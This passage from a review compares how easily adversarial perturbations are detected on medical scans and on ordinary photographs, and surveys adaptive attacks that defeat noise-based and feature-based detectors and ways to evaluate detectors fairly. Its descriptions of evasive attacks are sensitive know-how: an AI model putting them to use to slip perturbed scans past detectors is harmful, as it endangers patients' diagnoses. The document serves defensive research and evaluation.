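The inequality holds because AUC is the share of pairs of one diseased and one healthy image in which the classifier scores the diseased image higher. It does so in every pair where it classifies both images correctly, so the share of such pairs, $ts$, cannot exceed the AUC. The largest $p$ that satisfies both conditions is about 15.5%, with $s=1$ and $t=0.6125$. Even then, about 90% of the X-rays the classifier got right belong to the more common class.

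This matters because the attacks started from correctly classified images and, with two classes, a successful attack always switches the label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such X-rays are healthy and 100 are diseased. After the attack, the classifier labels 900 diseased and 100 healthy. A rule that flags every X-ray labelled "diseased" would flag 90% of the perturbed images and 10% of the clean ones, for an AUC of 90%, using only the classifier's label and no feature-space signature. If 99% of the attacked X-rays were healthy, the same rule would have an AUC of 99%.

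The penultimate features determine the classifier's answer, so a detector trained on them can learn to use the predicted class as a shortcut. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, the predicted class is almost no help in detecting attacks. It is unclear how much the detectors relied on the shortcut. The detector that used quantised features scored 87.63% against FGSM, less than the shortcut alone should give. For the retinal and skin images, the published accuracy and AUC are compatible with classes of equal size, so the same calculation is uninformative. Scoring each detector separately for each predicted label would remove the problem.

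### Photographs and X-rays in one study

Yao and colleagues ran the same five detectors on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with a ResNet-50 classifier for each. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison. In the table of AUCs below, the figure before each arrow is for ordinary BIM, and the one after it is for the version that also tries to make the features look normal:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, budget 8/256 | CIFAR-10, budget 16/256 | Chest X-ray, budget 1/256 |
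|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 76.4 → 30.1 | 87.5 → 24.0 | 100 → 71.3 |
| LID | 80.8 → 58.7 | 90.3 → 54.1 | 100 → 48.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.4 → 82.7 | 99.0 → 76.4 | 100 → 0.0 |
| Support vector machine | 96.9 → 87.9 | 99.0 → 85.8 | 100 → 16.7 |
| Neural network | 99.8 → 87.3 | 100 → 80.7 | 100 → 31.8 |

Under ordinary BIM, all five detectors did better on X-rays than on photographs, although the perturbations on X-rays were much smaller. With a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/256, the gap was 23.6 points for kernel density but only 0.2 for the neural network. The features of perturbed photographs evidently differ from those of clean ones in a way that a trained network can recognise but a density score often misses. Ma and colleagues described perturbed and clean photographs as having quite similar features, which fits the kernel density result much better than the neural network result.

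The budgets are also hard to match, because too few attacks on CIFAR-10 would succeed at 1/256, leaving little to detect. One alternative is to set each budget at the same multiple of the minimum needed for a 95% success rate. Yao and colleagues report that the success rate drops below 95% at budgets under 8/256 on CIFAR-10 and under 0.5/256 on X-rays. The X-ray budget of 1/256 is therefore twice the minimum, and the equivalent for CIFAR-10 is 16/256. With these budgets, the gap shrinks to 12.5 points for kernel density, 9.7 for LID, and 1.0 for both Mahalanobis distance and the support vector machine, and it disappears for the neural network.

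Scores of 100% don't show how much harder detection could get before the detectors began to fail, so the gap might reappear against a weaker attack. Testing X-rays at 0.5/256 alongside CIFAR-10 at 8/256 would have shown whether it did.

The evasive attack mostly reverses the order. Four of the five detectors, all but kernel density, did better on photographs than on X-rays. Mahalanobis distance kept an AUC of 82.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/256 but fell to zero on X-rays. At best, then, adversarial perturbations on medical images are easier to detect only when the attacker ignores the detector.

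### Number of classes, image size and pretraining

Even when the attacks are matched, CIFAR-10 differs from a set of X-rays in ways unrelated to medicine. It has ten classes, while the X-ray task had two, so an attack on CIFAR-10 pushes fewer of the features in a fixed direction.

Ma and colleagues built chest X-ray classifiers with two, three and four classes and attacked all of them. More classes made the attacks slightly more successful. At a budget of 0.3/255, BIM reduced accuracy to 1.60% with two classes, 0.72% with three and 0.19% with four. The researchers could have used these classifiers to test whether the number of classes also affects detection, but they ran the detectors only on two-class tasks.

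Lee and colleagues' results are a partial substitute, because they used the same networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes instead of 10. With the ResNet, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance was lower on CIFAR-100, falling from 99.57% to 96.90% for BIM, from 95.84% to 91.77% for CW and from 91.57% to 85.26% for DeepFool. The AUC of LID fell from 88.51% to 71.95% for DeepFool but rose slightly for BIM. More classes seem to make detection harder, but CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, which makes each class's average less precise.

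Detection results on medical datasets with four classes are mixed. Yao and colleagues' detectors caught ordinary attacks on brain CT scans almost perfectly, while Li and colleagues' detector did far worse on retinal OCT scans. Attacks can evidently be easy to detect even with more than two classes, though having only two may still help.

The images also differ in size, so the attacker could change 64 times as many inputs in each X-ray as in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Yao and colleagues used the larger ImageNet photographs only in their stress test and did not run the detectors on them, so the effect of size on detection remains unknown.

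Recent work has not closed this gap. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tested detection on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but attacked ImageNet with Diff-PGD, which the main medical studies did not use. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) tested only medical images. Comparing the two sets of results would repeat the 2019 study's problem of different attacks, networks and detectors.

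Pretraining could also make perturbations on medical images easier to detect. The medical classifiers started from networks trained on ImageNet, whereas Ma and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network in the LID paper on CIFAR-10 itself. A network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object has many features that a diagnosis does not need. If some of these barely vary on clean scans, a perturbation that activates them would stand out, and the signature would come from the network's earlier training as much as from the scans. Training the same medical classifier from random weights and repeating the detection test would show whether this happens.

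### What happens when the attack comes from another network

Transfer attacks help separate the effect of the image from the effect of the network. If perturbed scans were easy to detect simply because they are scans, the attacker's choice of network should matter little.

Yao and colleagues' transfer tests, at a budget of 4/256, included ordinary BIM as well as the evasive version, and VGG-16 classifiers as well as ResNet-50. For ordinary BIM, the table gives each detector's AUC, and the last column the share of attacks that changed the diagnosis:

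| Classifier | Images | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis distance | Support vector machine | Neural network | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Retinal | 98.7 | 99.5 | 100 | 92.1 | 100 | 83.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Chest X-ray | 92.6 | 79.5 | 95.4 | 24.1 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| VGG-16 | Retinal | 72.3 | 81.5 | 89.6 | 48.1 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16 | Chest X-ray | 46.4 | 81.3 | 89.2 | 73.6 | 98.5 | 98.3 |

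On X-rays with VGG-16, the attack changed 98.3% of diagnoses, and the kernel density detector scored the perturbed images as slightly less suspicious than clean ones, even though the attack was not designed to evade detection. When attackers had direct access to the classifier, most detectors had scored close to 100% with both designs, even at smaller perturbation budgets. The neural network detector remained reliable, with an AUC of at least 95.2% in all four rows.

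Much of the near-perfect detection on scans therefore depends on the attacker using the same network as the detector. With VGG-16, the AUCs for transferred attacks on X-rays (81.3% for LID and 89.2% for Mahalanobis distance) are close to those for direct attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/256 (80.8% and 91.4%). Yao and colleagues did not test transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, so these results do not show that such attacks are equally detectable on scans and photographs. Lu and colleagues had found that LID performed poorly against transferred attacks on digits and CIFAR-10, so the weakness is at least not specific to medical images.

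*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) identified ImageNet pretraining and differences in training data as two neglected influences on whether attacks transfer between medical classifiers. Yao and colleagues trained their substitute models on the real classifier's training data. A real outsider might have to use other scans, and the perturbations that succeeded might then contain even less of the pattern that detectors look for.

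### Differences among medical datasets

Medical images may also differ too much from one another to support a general claim. In a 2023 workshop paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. Each study based its conclusions on a single X-ray dataset, nine used only one network design, and nine reduced the diagnosis to two classes.

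Their own tests covered three collections of X-rays, seven models and 18 diseases. How well a classifier resisted attack varied greatly with the collection, the network and the measure of success, and some models were resilient. The tests measured resistance to attacks rather than how easily attacks could be detected, and detectability may not vary in the same way. But if an attack's success can depend on the collection of X-rays, a detection result from one collection is weak evidence about X-rays in general, and weaker still about all medical images.

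Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that the usual tasks make X-rays look more like photographs than they are. An ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject, while an X-ray can show several diseases of equal importance, and radiologists often disagree about which are present. Ma and colleagues kept only X-rays with a single label. Their classifier never had to deal with overlapping diseases, and neither did their detectors. (Ghamizi and colleagues report that vulnerability in that study decreased as classes were added, but the published accuracies show a slight increase.)

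A larger study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), found similar variation in transfer. It tested seven attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 on tissue slides, skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays. Among four convolutional networks, transferred attacks succeeded on average 52.8% of the time on chest X-rays and 95.4% on skin images. Among three transformers, the average was 100% on chest X-rays and at least 84.5% on every other kind of image. These figures need caution because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet but not trained further on the medical tasks, so they had not learned to diagnose anything.

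### A controlled comparison

An experiment to settle whether medical images really differ from natural images would need several datasets of each kind. The medical datasets could be retinal, chest and skin images, and the natural ones could be cats against dogs, cars against lorries, and two kinds of bird. With only one collection of X-rays and one of photographs, a researcher could not tell whether a difference came from the medical content or from peculiarities of those two collections, however many images each contained.

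Each task would have two classes of equal size, and all tasks would use the same number of training images and the same image dimensions. The researcher would train the same network design on each task from random weights, then repeat the experiment with ImageNet pretraining. The random start matters because ImageNet pretraining trains a network on images of cats and birds but not of retinas.

The attacks would need to be matched across datasets in two ways. One set of tests would use the same pixel budget on every dataset. The other would find the smallest budget at which 95% of attacks succeed on each dataset, then attack at one, two and four times that budget. Both sets would include transfer attacks, attacks that stop at the first error, and attacks that run for a fixed number of steps. Only successful attacks would count, since detecting images that fail to fool the classifier is a different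 problem.

The researcher would train and test the detectors on different patients or, for photographs, on different original images. To rule out the shortcut available in uneven data, the researcher would report results separately for each predicted class. The report would include both the AUC and the detection rate at 10% false alarms. With 1,000 perturbed images per dataset, a detection rate of 95% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

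Changing one condition at a time would then show where any gap comes from. The researcher could raise the number of classes from two to ten, shrink every image to 32 by 32 pixels, or add a set of very uniform photographs, such as faces in a fixed pose against a plain background. If perturbed images of cats and dogs were as easy to detect as perturbed images of retinas, the earlier gap would be due to how the experiments were set up. If only the uniform photographs matched the scans, the cause would be uniformity, which is not unique to medical images. If the gap remained after all these changes, across several datasets and with trained detectors as well as kernel density, that would be good evidence that it comes from the medical images themselves.

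## Whether a better detector could withstand adaptive attacks

Even if perturbed scans are unusually easy to detect, a detector is of little use to a hospital when an attacker can remove the signal it relies on. Most of the detectors that Yao and colleagues and Levy and colleagues defeated measured how typical an image's features are, so a defender could argue that a different signal would be harder to hide. The most promising recent candidate for medical images comes from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, who add random noise to a scan and check whether the diagnosis changes.

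### Testing a diagnosis with random noise

The method assumes that noise can be small compared with the image but large compared with the perturbation. In most of the tests, the attacks changed each pixel by 0.001 to 0.01, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska measured the noise's effect with structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. A clean image scored 0.837 against its noisy version, but a perturbation on its own scored 0.137.

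These scores don't fully explain the method, because adding noise doesn't take the perturbation out of the image. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, noise would raise it as often as lower it, and the average would stay the same. The method therefore depends on curvature. Let $f$ be the lead of the predicted diagnosis over the other one, and let $\eta$ be noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the image's inputs $x_i$. For weak noise, the average lead is approximately

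$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]\approx f(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

An attack increases the wrong diagnosis's lead, so it tends to end near a peak, where the curvature is negative and noise lowers the lead. Suppose an image has 150,528 inputs, the average curvature across them is −0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.03. The lead then falls by about 3.4 on average, so a lead of 2 becomes an average deficit of 1.4. A clean image hasn't been optimized to increase the lead, so the lead usually curves less around it.

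The detection rate averaged 94.8%, with 3.0% false alarms, but the averages for each pairing of network and dataset ranged from 89.0% (the transformer on retinal photographs) to 99.1% (ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays). The best noise level was 0.01 against DeepFool, whose perturbations were smaller, and between 0.02 and 0.05 against the other attacks, depending on the network and dataset. A hospital would have to choose a level without knowing which attack to expect.

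The lower rate of 86.1%, on all 624 chest X-rays, includes both failed attacks and scans that the classifier had misdiagnosed before any attack. On the 557 scans it had diagnosed correctly, the detector detected 93.8% of the attacked versions, including failed attacks. On the other 67, it detected only about 22%. Most of the gap between 93.8% and 86.1% comes from the classifier's mistakes. Leaving failed attacks out of the main results is defensible, since a perturbation that doesn't change the diagnosis does little harm.

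The more serious gap is that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report no attempt to make an adaptive attack. They list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, arguing that it is hard to make a perturbation that survives noise. They also cite neither the earlier noise-based detectors for photographs discussed below nor the studies that defeated them.

### Earlier noise tests on photographs

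*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a similar test. It adds noise to an image and measures how far each rival class gains on the predicted one, using logits instead of probabilities. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of images perturbed by PGD, with 0.2% false alarms. On ImageNet photographs, at a perturbation budget of 2/255, it caught between 99.6% and 99.9% across five networks. These detection rates are higher than the 2026 detector's on scans. The two tests differ in several ways, but their results give no sign that perturbed scans are easier to catch than perturbed photographs.

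Roth and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that searched for perturbations that worked on average across 100 noisy copies of the image. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms, and they concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

Two other groups soon showed that this attack had been too weak. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) designed an attack that makes a perturbed image's logits resemble those of clean images, both with and without noise. They tried it against the original test and against a small neural network they had trained on the same logits. The table gives detection rates in per cent on CIFAR-10, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Noise strength is the standard deviation of the noise, for pixel values between −1 and 1.

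| Noise strength | Original test, CW | Original test, CW averaged over noise | Original test, imitation | Trained network, CW | Trained network, CW averaged over noise | Trained network, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4 | 51.8 | 0.9 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 48.8 | 2.2 | 100 | 93.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 98.4 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 81.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 0.1 |

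Flagging images at random would have caught 5% of them, so both detectors rated the imitations as less suspicious than clean photographs.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) independently reduced the original test's detection rate to 0% on CIFAR-10, with every attacked image still fooling the classifier. They also explained why averaging over noise hadn't been enough. For each rival class, the test measures

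$$\text{drop}=\text{lead without noise}-\text{average lead with noise}$$

A large drop in the predicted class's lead under noise can mean that the prediction is fragile, or that the classifier was abnormally confident to begin with. Suppose noise reduces the lead from 6 to 5 on a clean image and from 30 to 20 on an ordinary PGD image. An attack that averages over noise might limit the second drop to 4, from 30 to 26, which is still four times the clean image's drop. An attacker who also aims for an ordinary level of confidence can match the clean image's drop from 6 to 5.

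The last row of the table fits this explanation. Noise of strength 10 turns about 92% of pixel values fully black or fully white, which leaves very little of the picture. The test still caught 98.6% of ordinary CW images, probably because of their high confidence before the noise, since Hosseini and colleagues had set the CW attack's target lead to 50.

The 2026 detector would mostly miss that sign of an attack, because it compares probabilities, which barely change when the classifier is very confident. If noise moves the lead from 1 to −1, the probability of the predicted diagnosis falls from 73% to 27%. If it moves the lead from 10 to 5, the probability falls by less than one percentage point. The detector therefore relies on attacked images having fragile predictions. Many did in its main test, because the attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed.

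### Adding a second test

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested a very similar detector against an adaptive attack in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. They added noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far a classifier's probabilities moved. This perfectly separated photographs perturbed by an ordinary attack from clean ones. Once the attack took the noise into account, the probabilities moved as little for perturbed photographs as for clean ones, and eventually less. They concluded that an informed attacker can easily bypass a noise test used alone.

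They therefore added a second test, which counts the steps a deliberate attack needs to change an image's label. Clean photographs resist random noise, but a deliberate attack can change their label in very few steps. A perturbed image that has become stable under noise usually lies deep inside the wrong class, so changing its label takes more steps. An attacker who alters an image to pass one test therefore tends to make it do worse on the other. With both tests, the detector caught 49% of adaptive attacks on ImageNet at a false alarm rate of 20%, compared with the 20% that random flagging would catch at that rate.

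The trade-off did not protect the detector. Tramèr and colleagues found perturbed images between the two extremes, stable enough to pass the first test and close enough to another class to pass the second. The detector caught none of them, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The original study's attack combined four goals without weighting them, and its software left out the sign step that PGD normally uses. Both omissions probably made the detector look stronger than it was.

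None of these tests used medical images, and attacks on scans usually have a smaller budget than the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. A smaller budget could be too small to both change a diagnosis and make the new one stable. Yao and colleagues' stress test suggests otherwise, since a budget of 1/256 moved the features of retinal images much further than those of photographs. The noise-based detector for scans has not been shown to fail, but the detectors most similar to it did, and there is no clear reason to expect it to do better on scans.

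### Training a detector against its attackers

A defender can also retrain the detector on the images that got past it. Hosseini and colleagues trained one on their own imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false alarm rate. A new attack aimed at the retrained detector reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. They then alternated between attacking and retraining, but the final detector caught only 2.9% of the next round of attacks.

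Their explanation is that such detectors depend on properties that the classifier doesn't need for accuracy. A classifier can be accurate whether or not its logits behave in a particular way under noise, so an attacker can change that behaviour and still get the wrong answer. On this view, a lasting detector would need a signal tied to the diagnosis itself, so that hiding the attack would also undo it. The experiments support this for logits on CIFAR-10, but they don't prove that every internal signal can be separated from the diagnosis.

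One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined resisted attacks better. It uses adversarial training, with a separate detector for each class trained on images computed to fool it. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses the class and that class's detector can reject the image. In the other, the detectors choose the class themselves. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, a stronger attack reduced the first version's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, and the second's from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of attack steps and trying ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the remaining resistance is probably real.

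Still, an ordinary adversarially trained classifier achieves more than 37% with no detector. The 37% figure also fits the pattern Levy and colleagues found, in which the mixture of Gaussians, paired with an adversarially trained classifier, resisted attacks better than the single Gaussian. In both cases, it is hard to say how much detection added to what adversarial training would have achieved alone.

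### What a convincing test requires

The inventors of the 13 defences had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got around every one. An adaptive test alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. Its value depends on what the attacker knew, how the researchers measured success, and how hard they tried to break the defence.

Tests of a detector should assume that the attacker knows how it works. Hosseini and colleagues take this rule from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. For a noise-based detector, the attacker would know the type and strength of the noise but not the random values the hospital will draw. Keeping the design secret might delay a real attacker, but defenders can't rely on secrecy once the detector is published.

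Success should mean a wrong diagnosis and no alarm on the same image. At a budget $\epsilon$, the measure is

$$S(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{attacked scans with a wrong diagnosis and no alarm}}{\text{all attacked scans}}$$

Ranking attacks by detection rate alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one attack changes the diagnosis on 990 of 1,000 scans and the detector catches 600 of those, while another changes 600 and the detector catches 300. The first attack has the higher detection rate (61% against 50%), but it leaves 390 undetected errors, compared with 300 for the second.

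This measure also counts failed attacks as attempts, which lowers the attacker's success rate. In the 2026 noise study, FGSM changed 71% of diagnoses and the detector missed 6.9% of the successful attacks on average, so about 5% of attempts would have produced an undetected error. For PGD, which changed 93% to 100% of diagnoses, the rate would have been about 4%. An adaptive test would show how far these rates rise.

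Every comparison has to use the same false alarm rate, with the threshold set on clean images from patients who appear nowhere else in the test. Yu and colleagues reported 49% at a 20% false alarm rate, and Roth and colleagues reported 71.4% at a 4.5% rate, so the two results can't be compared directly.

Testing several budgets shows whether the attack is sound, because a working attack should succeed almost every time once the budget is large enough. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one defence's evaluation because its attacks failed to reduce accuracy on digits to zero, even when they could change each pixel by half the brightness range. The attacks were probably weak, and a better one succeeded with a smaller budget. For scans, a sensible range would be from 1/255, the usual setting in medical studies, to about 8/255.

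Researchers also need to design the attack for the particular detector. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a two-sided Mahalanobis threshold might stop Yao and colleagues' attack but not an attack designed to evade that threshold. Testing a new medical detector against Yao and colleagues' attack is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace an adaptive attack designed for that detector. Automated attack software doesn't remove this need, because existing tools can't be applied directly to many defences that detect perturbed images.

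Medical research has no shared test of this kind. Dong and colleagues noted in their survey that the field lacks a unified and fair way to compare defences. They built a benchmark to help, but it covers adversarial training, not detection.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Evaluations of general-purpose detectors now often include attackers who know about the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a detector-aware test to five standard kinds of attack. The evaluation of *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, ends with attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together.

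*USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against an attacker with full access to both models. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's score, but the published formula has no weight to balance the two terms. If one term is much larger than the other, the attack may pursue only one goal. Tramèr and colleagues had raised the same concern about the unweighted attack on the two-part noise detector.

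Tests of detectors for medical images have lagged behind. Babuc's 2026 detector for microscope images was tested only against the standard forms of FGSM and PGD. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) used newer attacks, but none designed to evade its detector. The detector protects a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity as a list of 32,768 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. The detector picks the 256 features that respond more to perturbed images than to clean ones, counts how many are active for a new image, and flags the image if the count is too high.

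The best version of the detector combined three layers of the model. It caught 91 or 92 of 100 perturbed medical images, depending on the attack, compared with 99 or 100 of 100 on two collections of everyday images. The test was small, but it used the same detector and attacks on both kinds of image, and the medical perturbations were harder to catch.

The false alarm rate also changed with the type of image. The researchers set the threshold to flag 2% of clean images, and the detector flagged roughly that share when the test images came from the same collection. When they built the detector on everyday images and used it on medical ones, the published precision implies about 13 false alarms per 100 clean images in one test. When they built it on medical images and used it on everyday ones, the figure reached about 22. A hospital that installed such a detector without recalibrating it on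 its own scans could get far more false alarms than it expected.

Some newer attacks don't add pixel noise. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw an X-ray so that it looks much the same but the classifier gets it wrong. The attack lowered the diagnostic AUC of one network that looked for several diseases from 0.80 to 0.44. Smoothing or compressing the images raised it only to about 0.46, and adversarial training to 0.54.

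The study didn't test a detector, so it can't show whether one would withstand these images. Pal and colleagues suggest that defences built for pixel noise may not work on them. This is plausible because a redrawn X-ray need not contain the faint pattern that such defences detect. But some of the redrawn images may show a different disease. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the single-disease task but only 73.8% in the multi-disease task, so for about a quarter of the multi-disease images, the change in the classifier's output may have been justified.

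Foundation models, which learn from very large image collections and underlie many diagnostic tools, give attackers another route. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) introduced a single faint noise pattern that disrupts the features of several such models, including ones the attacker has never seen. The pattern works on many different tissue images, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. A later version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, describes how someone could insert the pattern, with methods ranging from tampering with slide holders or coverslips to altering files in transit. A defender may be able to reveal a fixed pattern by averaging many tampered images, which blurs out the tissue. An attacker could avoid this by switching between several patterns, so a fair test of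 a detector for these models would have to include that tactic.

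## What detectability says about the vulnerability of medical models

Several researchers hold that medical classifiers are unusually easy to fool, and some of them also report that the attacks are unusually easy to detect. If both are true, easy detection might make up for the classifiers' fragility, or it might be a symptom of that fragility.

### The evidence that medical models are fragile

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks. Some of their reasons were financial. If insurers and regulators come to rely on software to confirm a diagnosis, doctors, insurers and drug companies will have a motive to alter scans. They also gave technical reasons. Clinics capture images in a standard way, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of angle or lighting.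 Most diagnostic software builds on the same few ImageNet networks, so an attack designed for one system is more likely to work on another. Experts also disagree about borderline scans, so a reviewer may not notice that an attack has changed the software's answer.

They then ran PGD against classifiers for retinal, chest and skin images, and accuracy fell to 0% on all three. When they computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. They did not test classifiers of ordinary photographs, so the results show that medical classifiers are vulnerable but not that they are more vulnerable than other classifiers.

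Ma and colleagues compared the perturbation budgets needed to attack medical images and photographs. At a budget of only 0.3/255, PGD cut their chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 93.99% to 0.56%, and at 1/255 it cut it to zero. They reported that attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255, but that figure comes from an earlier paper and applies to attacks that must produce one chosen wrong answer. The X-ray classifier had only two diagnoses, so any wrong answer was enough, and the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In a closer comparison by Yao and colleagues, attacks needed about sixteen times the budget on CIFAR-10 photographs as on X-rays to succeed 95% of the time, though the photographs were also much smaller.

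A budget of 0.3/255 is also less than one brightness step. If an attacker saved the perturbed image in an 8-bit file, rounding would restore the original. The result therefore describes an attacker who can alter the numbers just before they enter the network, or one who works with a finer file format. (Many X-ray files use 12 bits, or 4,096 brightness levels, and there the same budget is nearly five steps.)

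The claim that medical models are especially vulnerable still appears in the literature. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 paper on malaria microscopy, attributes this vulnerability to the standardised look of medical scans.

### Whether large networks are to blame

Ma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of medical models mostly to the networks. They argue that ResNet-50 has far more capacity than a two-way diagnosis requires, and that the excess capacity causes the steep loss they saw around medical images.

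Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested this by training five networks of different sizes on each of three kinds of medical image. One was a plain five-layer network and the others were ResNets with 8 to 50 layers. All of them were between 95.0% and 97.5% accurate on clean images. Under PGD, their accuracies in per cent were:

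| Images | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Skin | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Retinal OCT | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

The smallest network was by far the hardest to fool, which supports Ma and colleagues' explanation, but the rest of the table fits it less well. On skin and OCT images, accuracy hardly changed between 20 and 50 layers. The largest drop on every kind of image came between the five-layer network and ResNet-8, which differ in design as well as depth because ResNets have shortcut connections that skip layers. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose, for each kind of image, the budget that most widely separated the best network from the worst, so the table shows the effect at its largest.

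How a model is trained also affects its vulnerability. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 61.1% on chest X-rays at ten times the perturbation budget in the table, but its accuracy on clean X-rays fell from 96.9% to 89.9%. This loss may be avoidable, because *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) reported no significant loss of diagnostic AUC on large collections of X-rays. The method used separate batch normalisation for clean and perturbed images, so the network rescaled the features of each kind with different averages. Much of the fragility therefore seems to come from how people build and train the classifiers, and a hospital could reduce it directly instead of trying to catch every attack.

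### Whether easy detection makes up for fragility

On the most hopeful reading, a medical classifier with a detector in front of it is safe because the detector catches nearly every attack, even though an attacker can change nearly any diagnosis the classifier makes.

Ma and colleagues came close to this view when they wrote that attacks designed for photographs are not really "adversarial" in the pathological sense. Such attacks disturb regions unrelated to the disease, and a detector can pick up the disturbance. But they expected the defender's advantage to be temporary, and suggested that a future attack might exploit the diseased regions and produce features that a detector couldn't tell from normal ones.

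Yao and colleagues' evasive attack achieved much of this by another route, so the hopeful reading holds only for attackers who ignore the detector.

### One sensitivity behind both findings

Medical models may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations for the same reason that those perturbations are detectable. In Yao and colleagues' stress test, a given change in pixels moved the features of medical images much further than those of photographs. A large movement can both change the diagnosis and push the features out of their normal range.

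Suppose that a diagnosis changes once the features have moved 2 units, and the detector raises an alarm once they have moved 6. Suppose also that each brightness step moves the features 8 units on scans and half a unit on photographs.

| Images | Budget in brightness steps | Movement of features | Wrong answer | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Photograph | 8 | 4 | Yes | No |
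| Scan | 1 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Scan | 0.5 | 4 | Yes | No |

With a perturbation of one brightness step, the scan is easier to attack than the photograph, but also easier to defend with a detector. The detector catches the attack only because the perturbation is four times as large as it needed to be. At half a step, the attack on the scan still succeeds and goes undetected, as does the attack on the photograph at eight steps.

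If this is roughly what happens, setting the budgets so that attacks succeed equally often should shrink the gap in detection. The gap did shrink in Yao and colleagues' data, but it did not close for most detectors, so sensitivity may not explain all of it.

The five networks in Rodriguez and colleagues' study would allow a better test of whether the same sensitivity explains both findings. If it does, a given perturbation should be harder to detect in the five-layer network than in ResNet-50, because it changes the five-layer network's features less.

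### Room to hide

If an attacker can easily move a medical image's features, the attacker can also move them back toward the normal range. Yao and colleagues call the vulnerability of medical images a "double-edged sword", because an attacker can use it to disguise a perturbation as well as to change a diagnosis.

Their main evidence is a comparison of chest X-rays with CIFAR-10 photographs. The evasive attack reduced the AUC of Mahalanobis distance to 0.0% on X-rays at a budget of 1/256, but only to 82.7% on photographs at 8/256. Averaged over all five detectors, the AUC after evasion was about 34% on X-rays, compared with 69% on photographs at 8/256 and 64% at 16/256.

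An AUC of zero is stronger evidence of the attacker's control than of concealment, because a two-sided detector could have caught those X-rays. The attack concealed X-rays better from LID, which performed close to chance on them. But LID did only slightly better on photographs, and kernel density did worse on photographs than on X-rays. The comparison supports the view that medical features give an attacker more freedom, but the size of the advantage depends on the detector.

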